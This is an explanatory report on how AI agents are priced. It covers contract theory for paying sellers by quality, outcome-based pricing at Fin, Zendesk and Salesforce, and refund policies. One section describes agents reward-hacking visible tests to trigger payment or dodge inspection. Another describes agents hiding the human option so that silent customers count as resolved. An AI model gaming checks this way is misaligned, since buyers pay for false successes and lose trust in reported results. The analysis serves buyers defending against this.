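### How to isolate the effect of pricing

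No published study appears to isolate how pricing affects a seller's efforts to reduce misbehavior. Demirer and colleagues measured how buyers respond to prices, and the Claude Code and GPT-6.1 Astra cases each involved one company with several possible motives. The incentive calculations show what a seller would gain under certain assumptions, but a company may not act on a gain of a few percent.

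GitHub's billing change in June 2026 offers a possible test. It shifted most of the cost of a looping Copilot agent from GitHub to the customer. If usage-based pricing weakens the incentive to reduce misbehavior, GitHub's harness should have improved more slowly after the change than it otherwise would have. Researchers could run older and newer versions of the harness on the same tasks with the same model, and measure the tokens used and the success rate. Using the same tasks would keep changes in customers' habits from distorting the result.

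Researchers would also need to test a harness from a seller that kept its pricing the same, because agents are improving regardless of pricing. Even then, two companies would be a small sample, and GitHub may have changed its priorities for other reasons. A stronger study would follow many vendors that changed their pricing at different times and check whether waste and hacking changed after each switch.

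## Contracts that pay for quality instead of tokens

Paying by the token also rewards a seller for secretly running a weaker model than the one the buyer ordered. Suppose the buyer pays $20 per million tokens for a strong model that costs the seller $12 to run. If the seller instead runs a weak model that costs $3, the buyer still pays $20 and the seller's profit rises from $8 to $17.

*Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) describes a seller's incentive to switch models as moral hazard and proposes that the buyer pay for the measured quality of the text instead of for tokens. This paper and those that followed explain the incentive but don't show that any seller acts on it.

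### The principal-agent model

Economists analyze such problems with the principal-agent model, in which a principal pays an agent whose work it can't observe. Here the principal is the buyer and the agent is the seller, not the AI agent. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) sets out the standard version. The buyer first announces a payment for each possible outcome. The seller then chooses an action, such as running a particular model, and bears its cost. The buyer sees only the outcome and pays the announced amount. Chance also affects the outcome, so a bad outcome doesn't prove that the seller cut corners.

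The model usually assumes limited liability, which means payments can't be negative. A seller may earn nothing for bad work, but it never owes the buyer money.

### Payment as a statistical test

Suppose a strong model passes the buyer's test on 80% of tasks and costs the seller $2 per task, while a weak model passes on 50% and costs $0.50. If the buyer pays w for each pass, the seller earns 0.8w − $2 on average with the strong model and 0.5w − $0.50 with the weak one. It prefers the strong model only if w is at least $5. In general:

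Payment per pass ≥ (difference in cost) / (difference in pass rate)

At $5 per pass, the buyer pays an average of $4 for work that costs the seller $2. The buyer pays the extra $2 because it can't see which model ran. If the weak model passed 70% of the time, a pass would be much weaker evidence that the seller had used the strong one, and the payment would have to rise to $15 per pass. The buyer might then do better to accept the weak model.

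Judging several tasks together makes the evidence stronger. Suppose the seller uses the same model for ten tasks and hands them in together. The strong model has an 88% chance of passing at least seven, compared with 17% for the weak one. If the buyer pays $22.75 when at least seven tasks pass and nothing otherwise, then on average the seller just covers its $20 cost with the strong model and loses money with the weak one. At $5 per pass, the same ten tasks would cost the buyer $40 on average.

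A seller that can mix the models could still gain by cheating on one of the ten tasks, because using the weak model for it saves $1.50 and lowers the seller's expected payment by only $1.20. The buyer can remove that gain by raising the payment to $28.40, which brings the average cost of ten tasks to about $25.

The rule about seven passes is a hypothesis test, in which the buyer pays if the results favor the strong model. Saig and colleagues linked the best contracts to the best statistical tests, including for buyers who don't know what each model costs the seller to run. In their experiments, not knowing these costs made the contracts only slightly worse.

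### Paying a share of the value

A seller can also save money by stopping the right model too soon. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) studies a seller that secretly chooses both the model and the number of tokens. The buyer pays the seller through a linear contract, which is a fixed share of the value of the work.

Sreenivas and Larson assume that quality rises quickly with the first tokens and then levels off:

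Quality = M(1 − e^(−kx))

Here x is the number of tokens, M is the highest quality the model can reach, and k determines how quickly it gets there. Let each point of quality be worth $1 to the buyer. If the seller receives a share α of that value and each token costs it c, then:

Seller's profit = αM(1 − e^(−kx)) − cx

The buyer's best share follows from this:

1. The seller adds tokens until the next one costs as much as it brings in, which happens when αMk × e^(−kx) = c.
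2. The first token brings in the most, αMk. If that is less than c, the seller does no work, so the share has to be above an activation threshold, τ = c/(Mk).
3. Above the threshold, e^(−kx) = τ/α, so quality is M(1 − τ/α).
4. The buyer keeps M(1 − α)(1 − τ/α). A higher share improves the work but leaves the buyer less of its value, and the best balance is at α = √τ, where the buyer keeps M(1 − √τ)².

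A seller with two models picks the one with the higher profit, where each model's profit is M[α − τ − τ ln(α/τ)]. If the strong model has the lower threshold, the seller always prefers it. If the weak model has the lower threshold, the seller uses the weak model at low shares and may switch to the strong one at a higher share.

Suppose the weak model has M = 60 and τ = 0.04, and the strong one has M = 85 and τ = 0.09. A buyer that could dictate the model would choose the strong one, pay the seller a share of 0.3 and keep $41.65. But at that share, the seller earns $10.76 with the weak model and only $8.64 with the strong one. The seller switches to the strong model at a share of about 0.487.

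| Seller's share | Model the seller uses | Quality | Payment | Seller's profit | Buyer keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.200 | Weak | 48.0 | $9.60 | $5.74 | $38.40 |
| 0.300 | Weak | 52.0 | $15.60 | $10.76 | $36.40 |
| 0.487 | Strong | 69.3 | $33.70 | $20.79 | $35.57 |

To get the strong model, the buyer would have to pay $24.10 more for work worth $21.30 more. The buyer therefore offers 0.2, knowing that the seller will use the weak model.

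This choice is best for the buyer but wasteful overall. The buyer and seller together gain $44.14, whereas a company that ran the strong model for its own use would gain $58.93. In theory, the seller could pay the buyer a fee in advance and keep the full value of the work. The seller would then gain most by choosing the right model and number of tokens. But limited liability rules this out, and few sellers would pay a customer for the right to do a task.

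### Testing the theory on small models

Sreenivas and Larson fitted their quality curve to six small open models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Gemma families. The models answered 2,962 competition math problems and 12,032 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The curve fitted closely once the researchers added an offset for the tokens the models used before they could answer anything. For the DeepSeek models, this was about 1,000 tokens on the math problems.

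A simple learning program then played the seller. In each of 2,000 rounds, it received a random share, chose a model and a token limit, and saw its profit on 16 questions. It learned to switch models at roughly the predicted share.

| Weak and strong model | Questions | Predicted switch | Learned switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1B and 3B | Math | 0.367 | 0.409 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B and 7B | Math | 0.731 | 0.817 |
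| Gemma E2B and E4B | Math | 0.255 | 0.286 |
| Llama 1B and 3B | MMLU-Pro | 0.589 | 0.633 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B and Gemma E4B | MMLU-Pro | 0.410 | 0.409 |

The program didn't switch in the pairs where the theory predicted no switch. A second program played the buyer against a seller that had finished learning. It tried 21 shares over 3,000 rounds and also settled near the predicted best share.

The buyer sometimes does better by paying for the strong model. Under the fitted values for the two Llama models on math, the buyer gets about $44.60 at the switching share, compared with $37.20 from the weak model. The higher share is worth paying because the strong model's ceiling is 82, while the weak model's is 50.

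Sreenivas and Larson set the costs in these experiments themselves instead of using real prices. They gave the weak model in every pair the same cost per token, and usually set the strong model's cost so that a switch would occur. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a profit-seeking program can find the predicted choices, but they don't show how often a real buyer would face the problem.

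In another test, three larger language models acted as the seller. They chose the strong model more often as the share rose, but all used fewer tokens than would have been most profitable. A seller that leaves these decisions to a language model may respond to a contract less precisely than the theory assumes.

### Paying for inspection only when it helps

Measuring quality can cost more than the work itself, and cheap checks are often unreliable. Under an adaptive contract, the buyer starts with a cheap check and decides from the result whether to pay for a closer inspection. The buyer announces in advance which results will lead to inspection and what it will pay in each case.

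*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) works out such a contract from data on 805 prompts. The seller could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini or GPT-4o, all now old models. The cheap check was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters. For the inspection, a person compared the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the researchers assumed that an answer the person preferred was worth $2 to the buyer.

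In the best contract, the buyer inspects only the short answers. It pays $0.47 for a short answer that wins the comparison, nothing for one that loses, and $0.03 for any long answer. Under these terms, the seller does best by using GPT-4o, and the buyer gains $1.00 per answer on average, 14% more than under the best contract that pays by length alone.

The gain depends on the seller not changing the length of its answers. An inspected answer brings in more than $0.03 on average if it has at least a 6.4% chance of winning the comparison. A seller could therefore profit by shortening its long answers, and the buyer would have to pay for more inspections.

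In a second case, Saig and colleagues used data on six OpenAI models, up to GPT-5, fixing bugs in real software. The buyer ran two tests and could then pay for eight more. Under the best contract, when tests were cheap, the buyer paid for the extra tests after the agent had passed both of the first two. When tests were more expensive, the buyer paid for them only after the agent had failed both, and when they were more expensive still, the buyer never paid for them.

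A buyer could also inspect at random. If it inspected one answer in a hundred and paid $47 instead of $0.47 for a good one, the seller's average pay would stay the same and inspection costs would fall by 99%. Inspecting even less often and paying even more could in theory reduce inspection costs to almost nothing, but no seller would accept a tiny chance of an enormous payment, and few buyers could afford to make one. Saig and colleagues therefore also studied contracts in which inspection can only lower the payment, as when a review finds a security flaw. Random inspection can still save the buyer money under these contracts, but nobody knows the most it could save.

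### When the buyer can leave at any time

The ten-task contract above assumes that the buyer stays for ten tasks, but most AI customers can leave whenever they like. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) showed that this freedom can ruin two common kinds of contract.

If the buyer pays per success and leaves after the first, the seller receives one payment whichever model it uses, so it prefers the model with the lower cost per success. In the data that Velasevic and colleagues used, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 1.22 times as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but cost 3.36 times as much to run. Each success therefore cost 2.75 times as much with Opus, and the seller would use Sonnet. The harm to this buyer may be small, since it still gets a success and pays only once. Sonnet succeeded 50% of the time and Opus 61%, so the buyer would wait for 2.0 attempts on average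 instead of 1.6.

The other contract pays only if every task succeeds. For a fixed number of tasks, it has the lowest average cost of any contract that gives the seller a reason to use the strong model. But if the buyer leaves after the first failure, the contract always ends with a failure on record, so the seller never gets paid and has no reason to use the strong model.

Under the contract that Velasevic and colleagues propose, payment depends on the whole record of passes and failures. The buyer divides the probability that the weak model would produce this record by the probability that the strong model would, and pays a fixed sum on leaving if the ratio is 1 or lower. If the strong model's pass rate is 80% and the weak model's is 50%, each pass multiplies the ratio by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each failure multiplies it by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5.

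| Task | Result | Ratio | If the buyer leaves now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Pass | 0.63 | It pays |
| 2 | Failure | 1.56 | It doesn't pay |
| 3 | Pass | 0.98 | It pays |
| 4 | Pass | 0.61 | It pays |
| 5 | Failure | 1.53 | It doesn't pay |

The seller needs about two passes for every failure. To set the sum, the buyer takes what the seller would save by using the weak model and divides it by a measure of how well the results distinguish the two models. The buyer repeats this calculation for every way it might decide to leave and uses the largest answer. For a buyer certain to leave after one task, the sum is $1.50/0.3, or $5, as before. For one certain to leave after ten, it is $21.21. The second figure is lower than the $22.75 calculated earlier because the formula makes the strong model the better choice for the seller but doesn't ensure that the seller covers its costs.

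An honest seller who uses the strong model still has a 20% chance of earning nothing under this contract if the buyer leaves after one task. If the buyer instead agrees to pay whenever the ratio is 20 or lower, that risk is at most 5% no matter when the buyer leaves, by the same reasoning as for the gambler in the token audit. But the looser limit also makes it easier to get paid for weak work, so the sum has to be larger. If the buyer might leave after one or two tasks, no sum is large enough, because even two failures bring the ratio only to 6.25 and the seller gets paid whether the tasks succeed or fail.

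A buyer that doesn't know the models' pass rates can instead test whether the seller delivers the promised quality. The buyer keeps a similar score, which rises when results fall short of the promise and falls when they exceed it. If the buyer chooses the right weight for each result, this score reproduces the ratios above exactly.

Velasevic and colleagues also designed a contract to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 more profitable for the seller than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The contract also favored Sonnet 4.5 over every other Claude model on the same leaderboard. In their artificial examples, however, a contract designed to deter one model sometimes failed to deter another that was both worse and more expensive. The leaderboard also uses only 50 tasks, so differences of about ten points in success rates could easily be due to chance.

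### What the buyer has to know and control

All of these contracts need a measure of quality. Sreenivas and Larson graded answers against a known key, but a buyer that had the key wouldn't need the model. If checking costs a fixed amount per task, the buyer's best share doesn't change, but its gain falls by that amount. At $20 per check, the buyer in the linear example would gain $18.40 instead of $38.40. If a check cost more than $38.40, the buyer would do better not to buy.

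The buyer may also have to know how often each model passes. Suppose it offers $5 per pass because it believes the weak model passes 50% of the time, when the true rate is 60%. It would have to pay $7.50 to get the seller to use the strong model, so the seller takes the $5 and uses the weak one. Pass rates change with every new version, and a buyer needs hundreds of tasks to measure them well. Linear contracts need less information, but they aren't always the best. In an example from Dütting and colleagues, the best linear contract leaves the buyer with 3, while the best contract of any kind leaves it with 3.5.

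The papers also assume that the buyer sets the terms. Saig and colleagues argue that large companies have some power to do so, while Velasevic and colleagues suggest that smaller buyers could act together. In the linear example, a buyer without that power would get a better model but end up with less money. If the buyer's best alternative were worth $30, a seller that set the terms could take a share of about 0.58. The seller would then use the strong model, and the total gain would rise from $44.14 to about $57.60. The buyer would keep $30 of that.

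Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen see three ways the market could develop. If sellers compete mainly on performance, payment for computing may remain the norm. If a few sellers dominate and charge close to monopoly prices, only powerful buyers will be able to negotiate payment by results. Or sellers may widely adopt payment by results because customers want it, as Amazon's guidance for companies already recommends. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen favor payment by results because it gives sellers a reason to do good work. They warn that the industry may not adopt it on its own, since early business practices often become standard even when better ones exist.

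Their argument treats an AI agent and the company that provides it as one party, partly because an agent may absorb its provider's goals in training. There is some evidence that agents don't respond to incentives directly. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, ran 240 trials with two models on 60 tasks and found that describing an incentive in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Giving the agent more resources raised success on the hardest kind of task from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. A test of that size could miss a small effect, but a contract probably has to influence the agent through the company's choices about models, computing and training.

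### What reward hacking does to each contract

Quality-based contracts pay according to a score, so they work only if a high score means good work. In their paper on adaptive contracts, Saig and colleagues acknowledge that a seller could manipulate a crude measure such as length. They consider code tests much safer because it is usually very hard to pass them without a correct program. That is reasonable for hidden tests that the agent can't edit, but doubtful when the agent can see or edit the tests, because it could then use the hacks described earlier.

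Hacking raises the payment per pass that the buyer must offer to get the seller to use the strong model. In the first example, $5 is enough because the weak model passes 30 percentage points less often than the strong one. If hacking increases the weak model's pass rate from 50% to 75%, the buyer has to pay $30 per pass. At 80%, the two models pass equally often, so no payment works. Dütting and colleagues give the general result that the buyer can't induce an action if the seller can produce the same outcomes more cheaply through another action or mix of actions.

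The linear contract can fail well before the scores are equal. Suppose hacking raises the weak model's measured ceiling from 60 to 70 at no extra cost, while its real ceiling stays at 60 and the strong model doesn't hack. The seller then earns more from the weak model at every share, so it never switches to the strong one. Based on the false scores, the buyer's best share is about 0.185. The buyer believes it keeps $46.48 but actually keeps $38.33.

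Hacking also undermines the main safeguard of linear contracts, that they work reasonably well even if the seller has options the buyer doesn't know about. At a share of 0.2, the seller can earn $5.74 with the weak model, so it would choose an unknown option only if that option paid at least as much. That requires at least $28.70 of quality, of which the buyer would keep at least $22.95. But the guarantee applies only to quality as the contract measures it. If the unknown option is a hack that scores 90 and produces nothing useful, the buyer pays $18 and gets nothing.

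In an adaptive contract, hacks can also affect which work the buyer inspects. In the bug-fixing case with moderately expensive tests, the buyer inspects only after the agent fails both of the first two tests, so an agent that hacks those tests avoids inspection. A buyer worried about hacking should therefore inspect some of the work that passes, even when doing so isn't worth the cost under the contract that is best in theory.

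An anytime contract counts a hacked pass as evidence that the seller used the strong model. If hacking raises the weak model's pass rate to 90%, its record will usually look better than that of a strong model that doesn't hack, and the seller will get paid more often. A longer record makes this worse because each false pass lowers the ratio further.

Using several different checks can help. Su shows that if the checks catch false claims independently, the chance of escaping all of them is the product of the chances of escaping each one. With three checks that each catch half of all hacks, one hack in eight gets through. Even so, if every piece of work were a hack, everything the buyer accepted would be false. The checks also have to fail for different reasons, so two sets of tests that run in the same way don't count as independent.

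Under limited liability, even a buyer that catches most hacks can impose only a weak penalty. The seller can lose at most its fee, which might be $5 for a task on which a missed hack costs the buyer $600.

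## Outcome-based pricing in products on sale

Several companies already charge a fixed fee for each request their customer-service AI agents resolve. This contract is simpler than the ones in the theory. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*, cite a survey by the investment firm ICONIQ in which 23% of companies building AI products used outcome-based pricing, up from 18% six months earlier.

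Buyers can't judge the fee without knowing what counts as a resolution. Many customers never say whether an agent solved their problem, so the seller needs a rule for whether a conversation counts as resolved when the customer stops replying.

### Fin's definition of a resolution

Fin, a customer-service agent from the company of the same name (formerly Intercom), costs $0.99 per resolution. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a resolution occurs when the customer confirms that Fin's last answer helped, or leaves without asking for more help. The company calls the second case an assumed resolution.

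A customer who gives up in frustration and leaves costs the buyer $0.99, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. The buyer pays nothing if Fin only sent a greeting, or if the customer left after a clarifying question from Fin.

If the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, Fin deducts the charge, even in a later billing period. The deduction applies only within that conversation, so the buyer could pay a second $0.99 if the customer opens a new one about the same problem.

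Sher writes that the buyer never pays if the customer asks for a person. That is hard to reconcile with another term, under which a conversation still counts as resolved if Fin responds to that request by collecting more information and the customer then stops replying.

Fin also charges for some results that aren't resolutions. When Fin completes a procedure that the buyer designed to end with a handoff to staff, the buyer pays $0.99 on top of the wages of the employee who finishes the job. Matching a sales prospect to the buyer's criteria costs $9.99. Fin's software applies all these rules itself, but the buyer can look up every conversation it paid for and set a hard limit on spending.

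### How Zendesk and Salesforce treat silence

Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, charges for each "verified resolution" by its AI agent. Once the customer has been silent for 72 hours, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent resolved the request. The buyer pays nothing if the model judges that it did not, or if a person had to take over. Tutova (2026), in *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service*, gives the price as $1.50 for resolutions bought in advance and $2 for others.

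The second check should remove some false resolutions. Zendesk describes the evaluation model as independent confirmation, and it is separate from the agent, but Zendesk runs both, so this isn't an outside audit. The model also checks only the text of the conversation. If the agent wrote that it had issued a refund and the payment never went through, the conversation could still pass. The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* gives the example of a shopper who gives up and buys furniture from a competitor. After 72 hours, that shopper looks the same as one who got help.

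Salesforce charges $2 per resolution for its Help Agent. Martin, in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, reports three conditions:

1. The customer and the agent exchanged at least two turns of messages.
2. The customer's final feedback was not explicitly negative.
3. The customer did not go on to a human, or gave explicitly positive feedback at the end.

A customer who gives no feedback and doesn't ask for a person counts as satisfied after two hours in a chat or ten minutes on the phone. Martin reported in *Huge Agentforce Pricing Shift* that when Salesforce launched the product, it promised no charge if the customer "walks away unhappy". Under the formal rule, the promise holds only if the customer first complains or asks for a human. Prasad Raje, a Salesforce executive, told Martin that the company can't see why a customer closes the tab.

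| Product | Price | When a silent customer counts as resolved | Reversing a charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fin | $0.99 | On leaving after an answer | Automatic if the customer returns to the same conversation |
| Zendesk | $1.50 or $2 | After 72 hours, if Zendesk's model agrees | A return within 72 hours prevents the charge |
| Salesforce Help Agent | $2 | After two hours, or ten minutes by phone | Salesforce supplies transcripts so the buyer can check that it applied the rules |

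In all three cases, the seller decides whether the outcome occurred and pays the computing cost of failed attempts. Salesforce's transcripts can show whether Salesforce followed the rules, but they don't help a buyer who objects that the rules count an unhappy customer as a success.

*Salesforce’s new prepackaged service agent gets progressive disclosure right* advises buyers to get the definition of a resolution in writing, because sellers may game any measure that determines their pay. The advice applies to Sierra, Bret Taylor's agent company, which also charges per resolution.

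### Disputes over the count

Zendesk's earlier rules caused disputes. Zendesk said they counted some automatic email replies as resolutions if neither the customer nor an employee wrote back within 72 hours. A request could therefore become billable because the support team was slow to reply and the customer didn't write again.

In Zendesk's forum thread *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, one customer reported checking 100 tickets and finding that the automation had not resolved about 30 of them. The customer pointed out that staff may take longer than 72 hours to reply in peak season, and proposed counting a resolution only when the person asking for help clicks to confirm it. In May 2024, another customer on Zendesk's forum reported about 1,300 resolutions in 30 days, many of them false, against a monthly allowance of 210. That customer expected to pay over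 $10,000 more a year.

Complaints like these don't show how often errors typically occur, and Zendesk has since changed its rules. It introduced the current categories on 18 May 2026 and has added a table that shows which tickets it counted (Zendesk, 2026). Buyers can now find doubtful charges more easily, though they still have to read the conversations. Requiring a click would cause the opposite problem, because many satisfied customers would never click and the seller would go unpaid for good work.

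### What a true resolution costs

Suppose a buyer receives 1,000 requests, the seller counts 60% as resolved, and 10% of those are wrong. The buyer pays for 600 resolutions but gets only 540. If e is the share of counted resolutions that are wrong, then:

Cost per true resolution = price per counted resolution / (1 − e)

The table includes the marketing-software company HubSpot, which charges $0.50 per resolved conversation, according to The Pricing Conundrum.

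| Price per counted resolution | Bill | Cost per true resolution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.50 (HubSpot) | $300 | $0.56 |
| $0.99 (Fin) | $594 | $1.10 |
| $1.50 (Zendesk, bought in advance) | $900 | $1.67 |
| $2.00 (Salesforce Help Agent) | $1,200 | $2.22 |

The sellers define a resolution differently, so they would not count the same 600. A lower price under a loose definition can cost more per true resolution than a higher price under a strict one. If 30% of billed resolutions are errors, the rate that the customer on Zendesk's forum found, a price of $1.50 works out to $2.14 per true resolution, which is more than a price of $2 with no errors.

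Refunds slightly lower the cost per true resolution. If 40 of the 60 customers with unsolved problems return to the same conversation, Fin deducts $39.60 from the bill and the cost falls to $1.03. If five of the 20 who don't return switch to a competitor, and each was worth $100 in profit, the buyer loses $500, almost as much as the whole bill.

Failed attempts also cost the buyer money, because its staff still have to help those customers. If staff handle all 400 uncounted requests at $6 each, the buyer spends $2,400, about four times the Fin bill. A buyer comparing agents therefore has more to gain from a higher rate of true resolutions than from a lower fee.

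### Why software work is harder to sell by result

GitHub Copilot and Replit's agent charge by use or effort, although a finished code change would seem a natural unit to charge for. The venture capital firm a16z regards an implemented change as what a coding agent sells, and suggests charging for it in credits, with a small bug fix costing less than a feature that involves several files. The buyer would then know roughly what each kind of task will cost, but would still pay if the result is bad.

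Customer service suits outcome-based pricing because companies already count the requests they receive and know what staff cost. Each request is also short, so a failure costs the seller little. A coding agent's token use is much harder to predict, and one long run can cost the seller more than hundreds of customer service requests.

Software faults also take longer to appear. A customer whose refund hasn't arrived usually complains within days, but an error in a tax calculation may go unnoticed until the end of the year. By then other people may have edited the same code, so the buyer and seller could reasonably disagree about who caused the error. The result also depends on the buyer, who writes the task description, supplies the tests and decides how to use the program.

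Suppose a seller charged $20 for each accepted change. If the buyer decided what to accept, it could reject a good change and copy the solution. If automated tests decided, the agent could trigger the fee by tampering with the tests. If the seller decided, the buyer would have the same problem as with a customer-service agent, but would lose more from each mistake.

Better measurement solves only part of this. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026), in *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI*, study how a client should divide payment between results and inputs, such as hours or computing. Their formula is:

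Weight on outcomes / weight on inputs = noise in the cost signal / noise in the outcome signal

Noise here means the variance in a signal that is unrelated to the seller's effort. AI agents that work inside a client's systems can record their own accuracy and decisions, which makes outcomes easier to observe and shifts payment toward them. But outcomes also depend on other things, such as market conditions or the client's own work, and keeping more records of the agent's activity doesn't remove that noise.

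For example, suppose the cost signal has a variance of 2 and the outcome signal has a variance of 4, with 3 from measurement error and 1 from outside influences. The ratio is 2/4, so outcomes get a third of the weight. Perfect measurement would remove the 3, raising the ratio to 2/1 and the weight on outcomes to two thirds. Raising that weight further would require separating the agent's contribution from the outside influences.

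Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos conclude that where outcomes are hard to attribute, a mix of outcome and input charges is the final form of the contract rather than a step toward pure outcome-based pricing. For software, this favors a fee for computing plus a bonus for changes that survive for some months. The same formula also suggests that hidden reasoning strengthens the case for paying by outcome, because it makes costs harder to check.

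The argument is mainly theoretical. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos compare its predictions with the public practices of five companies and treat the match as a sign that the theory is plausible, not as a test of it.

### Easy cases, doubtful successes and the price of risk

A seller that earns nothing from failures has a reason to avoid hard requests. Suppose each attempt by Fin costs the seller $0.40 in computing, an invented figure. At $0.99 per resolution, an attempt is profitable on average only if it has more than about a 40% chance of success. If the chance is 20%, the seller loses about $0.20 on average. But at $6 of staff time per request, the attempt would save the buyer $1.20 on average, so the buyer and seller together would gain from it.

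Sellers have a reason to take on harder requests too, because they compete on the share they resolve. Salesforce (2026) cites an average resolution rate of 76% for Fin, and Salesforce says its own agent resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries on its help site. These rates can't be compared directly, since the requests and definitions differ. A buyer could run two agents on similar requests and compare how many each truly resolves. An agent is also sometimes right to give up early, because customers with difficult problems may prefer to reach a person quickly.

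Counting doubtful successes is a more serious problem. An agent that makes the human option hard to find will cause more customers to go silent, and under Fin's or Salesforce's rules many of those count as resolved. The seller collects its fee at once, while the buyer may lose the customer months later without knowing why. A buyer that surveys its customers might notice falling satisfaction and drop the seller, but one that relies on the seller's dashboard would see only a rising resolution rate.

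Sellers may also charge extra for taking on the risk of failure. Salesforce's prices allow a rough comparison because it also sells agents by the action, at $0.10 for most actions. If each of the 1,000 conversations took five actions, the usage bill would be $500, compared with $1,200 for 600 resolutions. The bills would be equal at 12 actions per conversation. Much of the difference might pay for the Help Agent's ready-made setup and data queries, which Salesforce otherwise charges for separately, rather than for risk.

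Fin originally charged $0.99 per resolution although it expected each one to cost $1.21, according to Rike and Buchanan, and it lost money until its costs fell. It now earns margins that its chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, compares to those of ordinary software. An outcome price lets the seller keep the savings when computing gets cheaper, unless competition forces the price down. In a sign of such competition, HubSpot replaced its charge of $1 for every conversation its agent handled with $0.50 for each one it resolved in April 2026. At a 60% resolution rate, the bill for 1,000 conversations would fall from $1,000 to $300.

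### Outcome prices mixed with usage charges

Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* also lists Oracle and Pegasystems as companies using outcome-based pricing, and predicts haggling over definitions. Companies often combine outcome-based pricing with older forms of pricing.

Salesforce launched Agentforce agents in late 2024 at $2 per conversation, whether or not the agent solved the problem. It then added charges per action, followed by licenses for each user and the $2 price per resolution, and now sells all four options. In the 1,000-request example, charging per resolution instead of per conversation cuts the bill from $2,000 to $1,200. In December, LeMagIT's *Monétisation des agents IA et des serveurs MCP* (2026) reported that Salesforce was also starting to charge usage credits when more autonomous agents connect to its software through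 its MCP server, a standard gateway for AI tools.

Salesforce also agreed in June to acquire Fin, a cheaper competitor to its own product, for about $3.6 billion. Salesforce's *Self-Service Pricing* now lists Fin at $0.99 per resolution with a minimum commitment, so a buyer whose agent resolves too few requests may pay for resolutions it never received.

These changes mostly add to outcome-based pricing rather than abandon it. The Pricing Conundrum predicts that outcome charges will shrink to one part of the price as agents take on broader work, which is consistent with Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos' argument about attribution.

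In November 2026, Zendesk announced plans that widen the definition of an outcome. Its Unlimited plans, which are in early access, drop the fee for each employee who uses the software and charge from $0.99 for each customer issue resolved in a conversation. Tutova reports that an issue counts whether AI, a person or both resolved it. If the agent resolves 600 of 1,000 issues and the buyer's staff resolve the other 400, the buyer pays Zendesk $990 at that starting price, including $396 for the issues its staff resolved. Zendesk earns the same fee either way, and probably spends less on computing when an employee does the work. The buyer may still save money without the per-employee fees, but Zendesk has less reason to improve its agent than if it charged only for issues the agent resolved itself.

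## Refunds, credits and service-level agreements

Under outcome-based pricing, the buyer owes nothing for a failure that the seller's rules recognize. A buyer billed by usage has to rely on the seller's refund policy or on a service-level agreement (SLA), a contract term that promises a measured level of service and states what the buyer gets if the seller misses it.

### Four kinds of repayment

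Suppose the online shop pays $3 for an agent to correct its tax function. It might get money back for four different reasons.

| Repayment | What went wrong | What the shop gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Billing-error refund | The seller charged the $3 twice | The extra $3 |
| Goodwill credit | The agent worked poorly for a week and customers complained | Whatever the seller chooses to give |
| Service credit under an SLA | The service was down for longer than the SLA allows | A set percentage off a later bill |
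| Refund for poor work | The agent left the tax wrong | The $3, if the seller's terms allow it |

A billing-error refund only returns money the customer never owed. A seller can give a goodwill credit to customers whose runs went badly, but it decides whether to give one and how large it is. Anthropic's reset of subscribers' limits in April 2026 was a credit of this kind. A service credit is a contractual right, but it usually depends on whether the service was running. Only a refund for poor work depends on whether the agent did the task.

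In OpenAI's *Service credit terms*, a "service credit" is a prepaid balance that customers spend on OpenAI's products, not compensation for a missed SLA.

### Replit's refund policy

Replit, which charges for its coding agent by effort, does not promise refunds for poor work. According to Replit's *Billing and refunds*, AI usage charges are non-refundable because each reflects computing Replit has already used to run the customer's tasks. A customer who suspects an error can contact support with the amount, the date and the payment number.

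To avoid surprise charges, Replit advises customers to set a budget, ask the agent for a plan before it builds anything and use the cheaper modes. An earlier version of Replit's *Billing and refunds* also recommended a setting that makes the agent review its own work to avoid "costly rework". This advice leaves customers to prevent rework, and the precautions may cost money too, since Replit can charge for planning even when the agent changes no code. Subscribers now have a Free Mode with a limited allowance, which may cover small repairs at no extra cost.

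Replit refunds its own billing errors. It introduced effort-based pricing for new users on 18 June 2025 and began moving existing users to it on 2 July. For just over six hours on 11 July, a fault in the cost calculation made many charges much too large. According to Replit's *Effort-Based Pricing Recap*, this affected about 6% of paying users. Replit identified them and repaid them automatically. It also gave $10 in credits to every active user who had tried the new pricing, as an apology for a poor rollout.

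Replit promised to reimburse the full cost of the affected checkpoints, not just the excess. A customer charged $9 for a checkpoint that should have cost $2 would get back all $9 and keep the work. Replit's reason for refusing refunds is that the computing has already been used, but that was also true of these checkpoints, so the refusal is a choice about who bears the cost. There is still a practical case for refusing refunds for poor work, because they would be a permanent expense and Replit would have to judge each claim. The July error lasted an afternoon, and Replit could identify every affected charge from its own records.

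Three complaints on Replit's forum describe customers seeking refunds for bad runs. These are individual reports, and none includes Replit's records of what happened.

- In *$16.93 for 35 seconds of usage of editing dialog*, a customer wanted a darker green background on two buttons. The agent seemed to work for 10 or 20 minutes, and Replit charged $16.93. The customer wrote that support refused a refund as company policy.
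- In *Where is the refund policy for bugs the agent creates*, a customer said the agent had created a bug that left an app showing a white screen for three days. The customer paid for the repair, asked for compensation and was told to look at the billing page.
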